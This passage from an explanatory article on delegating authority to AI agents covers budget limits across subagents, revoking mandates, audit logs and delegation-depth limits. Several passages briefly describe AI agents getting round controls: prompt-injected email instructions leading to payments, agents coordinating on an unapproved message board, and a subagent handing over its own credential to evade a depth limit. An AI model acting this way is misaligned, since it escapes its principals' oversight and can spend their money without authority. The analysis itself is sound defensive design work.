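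In a harsher test, which assumed that the attacker already controlled the AI model, Muruaga inserted the harmful action directly into 609 combinations of tasks and attacks. No attempt to send data or money out succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for attempts to delete things, and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for attempts to tamper with things such as calendars and scheduled payments.

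The restrictions also blocked useful work. Over 949 test cases, the share of tasks the AI agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving approval. Completion fell most for banking tasks under the stricter setting, from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent. A real office manager might be slower than the simulated approver, or approve too much. The check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of cases on an idle computer, excluding network delays.

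Muruaga did not test the system in a working company, or against an attacker who adapts over many steps. The system's count of past actions resets with each session, so an AI agent could read a confidential file in one session and email its contents to an outsider in the next.

### Splitting $20,000 between two AI subagents

Neither system fully solves the conference budget problem. Muruaga's does not check the amount inside a payment, so it could let a permitted payment through whether it was for $35 or $35,000. MANDATO can set a maximum total, but Racioppi lists how such totals interact with delegation as an open design question.

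To see why the question is hard, suppose the firm's AI agent appoints one subagent for the venue and another for catering, and gives each a limit of $20,000. Neither limit is higher than the original, so each sub-mandate looks valid when the proxy compares it with the firm's mandate. The first subagent pays $14,000 for a venue and the second pays $11,000 for food, so the firm spends $25,000 even though both stayed within their limits. Zhou and Zhang describe the same failure with two purchasing agents that may each buy one item, when the user wanted only one in total.

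The firm could instead fix shares of $12,000 and $8,000. That would keep the total down, but it would rule out a $13,000 venue even if the food cost only $5,000. A shared balance is more flexible:

| Request | Balance before | Result | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue AI subagent asks to pay $14,000 | $20,000 | Permitted | $6,000 |
| Catering AI subagent asks to pay $11,000 | $6,000 | Refused | $6,000 |
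| Catering AI subagent asks to pay $5,500 | $6,000 | Permitted | $500 |

The system has to check the balance and reserve the money in a single step. Otherwise both AI subagents could ask at the same moment, each see $20,000 and receive permission. The system also has to keep the money reserved if a payment times out, because the hotel may have received the payment. Payment systems often catch accidental repeats by numbering each request. Zhou and Zhang warn that an AI agent may change its plan after a timeout, for example by splitting the purchase in two, and the new requests would not carry the old number.

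*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, addresses the problem by subtracting each AI subagent's limit from its parent's remaining budget. The firm's AI agent could not hand out $20,000 twice, because the first limit would use up the whole budget. This brings back the inflexibility of fixed shares, but it keeps the total within $20,000 however many AI subagents there are.

Suppose the catering AI subagent wants a third AI agent to order a $300 cake. The sub-mandate would be narrower in every respect, naming one bakery, one day and a limit of $300. The proxy still refuses it, because the firm's mandate allows only one step of delegation. The old manual for company secretaries has the same rule for powers of attorney. The catering AI subagent can order the cake itself, or return the job to the main AI agent, which may appoint the third one directly. Wang allows up to five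 steps but requires the human owner to sign for every new AI subagent, which is closer to the old rule against sub-delegation.

These limits work best when one organisation controls the payments. In the dispute over the $35,000 hotel contract, the booking company's AI agent dealt with the hotel through its own systems, so the accounting firm's proxy would never have seen the contract. The hotel would have had to ask for the mandates and know how to read them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Racioppi also says MANDATO so far handles only a single authority.

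### Taking authority back

A dismissed human agent may still bind his principal if she has not told the people he deals with. Software can shorten the period in which this can happen, because the service can check before each act whether the mandate is still valid. In MANDATO, the principal signs a withdrawal and the system sends it to every proxy. If a proxy's information about withdrawals is too old, it refuses all requests until it has updated. Since the proxy checks the whole chain, withdrawing the main AI agent's mandate should also stop the venue and catering AI subagents.

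Cancelling authority is less simple if an AI subagent has received it from two places. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that cancels one link but lets a shared AI agent keep its access while another valid path remains. If the catering AI subagent also works on the firm's staff party, it could continue with the party after the firm cancels the conference. The payment service would need to identify which path each payment relied on, or the AI subagent could pay the conference caterer using the authority it was given for the party.

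Withdrawing an agent's authority does not undo what it has already done. Wang notes that freezing an AI agent stops it from signing new payments but does not recall the ones it has signed. No one can recall information that has reached its recipient, either. If the firm cancels the conference at three o'clock and the $14,000 payment timed out a minute earlier, the firm should treat the money as possibly spent until the hotel confirms whether it received the payment.

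Authority can also outlast its purpose when no one withdraws it. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. The expiry date in a mandate limits this problem, and Feinstein and Nou suggested the same remedy for American agencies.

### Records for a later claim

MANDATO logs each request with the mandates it relied on, the decision and the result of each check. Each entry includes a code calculated partly from the entry before it, so anyone who checks the codes can tell if an old entry has been changed. An outside service periodically adds a timestamp. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator could still suppress entries made since the last timestamp. Muruaga uses a similar log and has the system block any action it cannot record.

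In the conference dispute, such a log would have shown where the $20,000 limit disappeared, who decided that payments could go ahead without a person's confirmation, and whether the AI agent had stopped to ask at a liability firebreak. This depends on every company in the chain keeping a log and producing it when asked.

Racioppi also provides for ratification. A principal can sign an approval of an action that the proxy refused or sent to a person, and the system adds the approval to the log without changing the original entry. This differs from ratification in agency law, where a principal approves a contract that someone has already made for her. A payment that the proxy refused never took place, so approving it later is closer to giving fresh authority.

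### Does a ban make people share credentials?

Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that strict limits on delegation can make a system less safe. Karp gives the example of a user who is allowed to read and change a database but has reached the maximum delegation depth. She wants to run a search with a program she does not fully trust. The safe course is to give the program permission only to read, but the depth limit forbids that. She may therefore give it her own credential, which also lets it change the data. The log will then record the program's actions under her name.

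A depth limit can also break a working system. A customer might allow three steps because its supplier needs three, and orders would then fail if the supplier added a fourth to have someone countersign each one for security. Karp would replace the ban with a request, such as "Please do not delegate", and ask anyone who delegates anyway to record a reason, which would let the organisation learn from the exceptions.

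Karp draws on consulting experience and gives no measurements, and the argument is mostly about people. It does fit Langbein's trustees, who got around the ban on delegating investments by routinely approving an adviser's choices. The argument is convincing against depth limits that allow no exceptions. If the proxy rejects the $300 sub-mandate for the cake, the catering AI subagent might hand over its own credential, which has a higher spending limit and covers more suppliers. Permitting the extra step, with the narrower limit and a log entry, would be safer. The firm could keep the depth limit for large payments and relax it for small ones.

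The argument is weaker against limits on what an AI agent may pass on. Karp's own example depends on attenuation, the ability to hand over less authority than one has. A polite request would also do little to restrain an agent that has picked up a hostile instruction from a web page. The $20,000 limit should therefore stay firm even if the limit on delegation depth does not.

Designers can also make credentials harder to share. Zhou and Zhang describe MiniScope, which keeps reusable credentials with an intermediary so that the AI agent never holds them. Someone with permission can still make the request on another's behalf, which is the other workaround Karp mentions.

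### What a permission cannot judge

A payment can satisfy every limit and still be a bad idea. The proxy would let the venue AI subagent spend $14,000 on a hotel that is too small for the guests, or on one that pays the subagent's developer a commission. MANDATO records a stated purpose beside each request but does not check whether the request serves it. In Racioppi's words, its limits restrict "authority, not judgment". A price limit would not have stopped Alt either, since he paid De Bussche's minimum price.

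Muruaga's system goes a little further by comparing each action with the task the user declared. This stopped many attacks, but 18 of the 609 in the harshest test still succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task. If the task includes adding events to a calendar, for example, a rule based on types of action would allow false events as well as real ones.

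An AI agent can also choose a plan that needs more authority than the task requires. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of writing a report from confidential records. One processes the records on the company's own computers, and the other sends a larger set of data to an outside service. A system that grants exactly the permissions the second plan needs will look strict, although the first plan would have disclosed less. Someone has to compare the plans before the permissions are set, which takes judgment about quality, cost and privacy.

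Permission checks also miss requests that AI agents make to each other outside the official channel. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had coordinated through a message board nobody had approved. If an agent without permission to make payments persuades an authorised agent to make one, the payment arrives with a valid credential.

The request that an AI subagent receives may come from a stranger rather than the user. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an AI agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains an instruction to make a payment, which the AI agent passes to an AI subagent that handles finance. If the AI agent passes on its own read-only authority, attenuation blocks the payment. If the AI subagent already has authority to pay from another source, the bank receives a valid request and cannot tell that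 the instruction came from the email.
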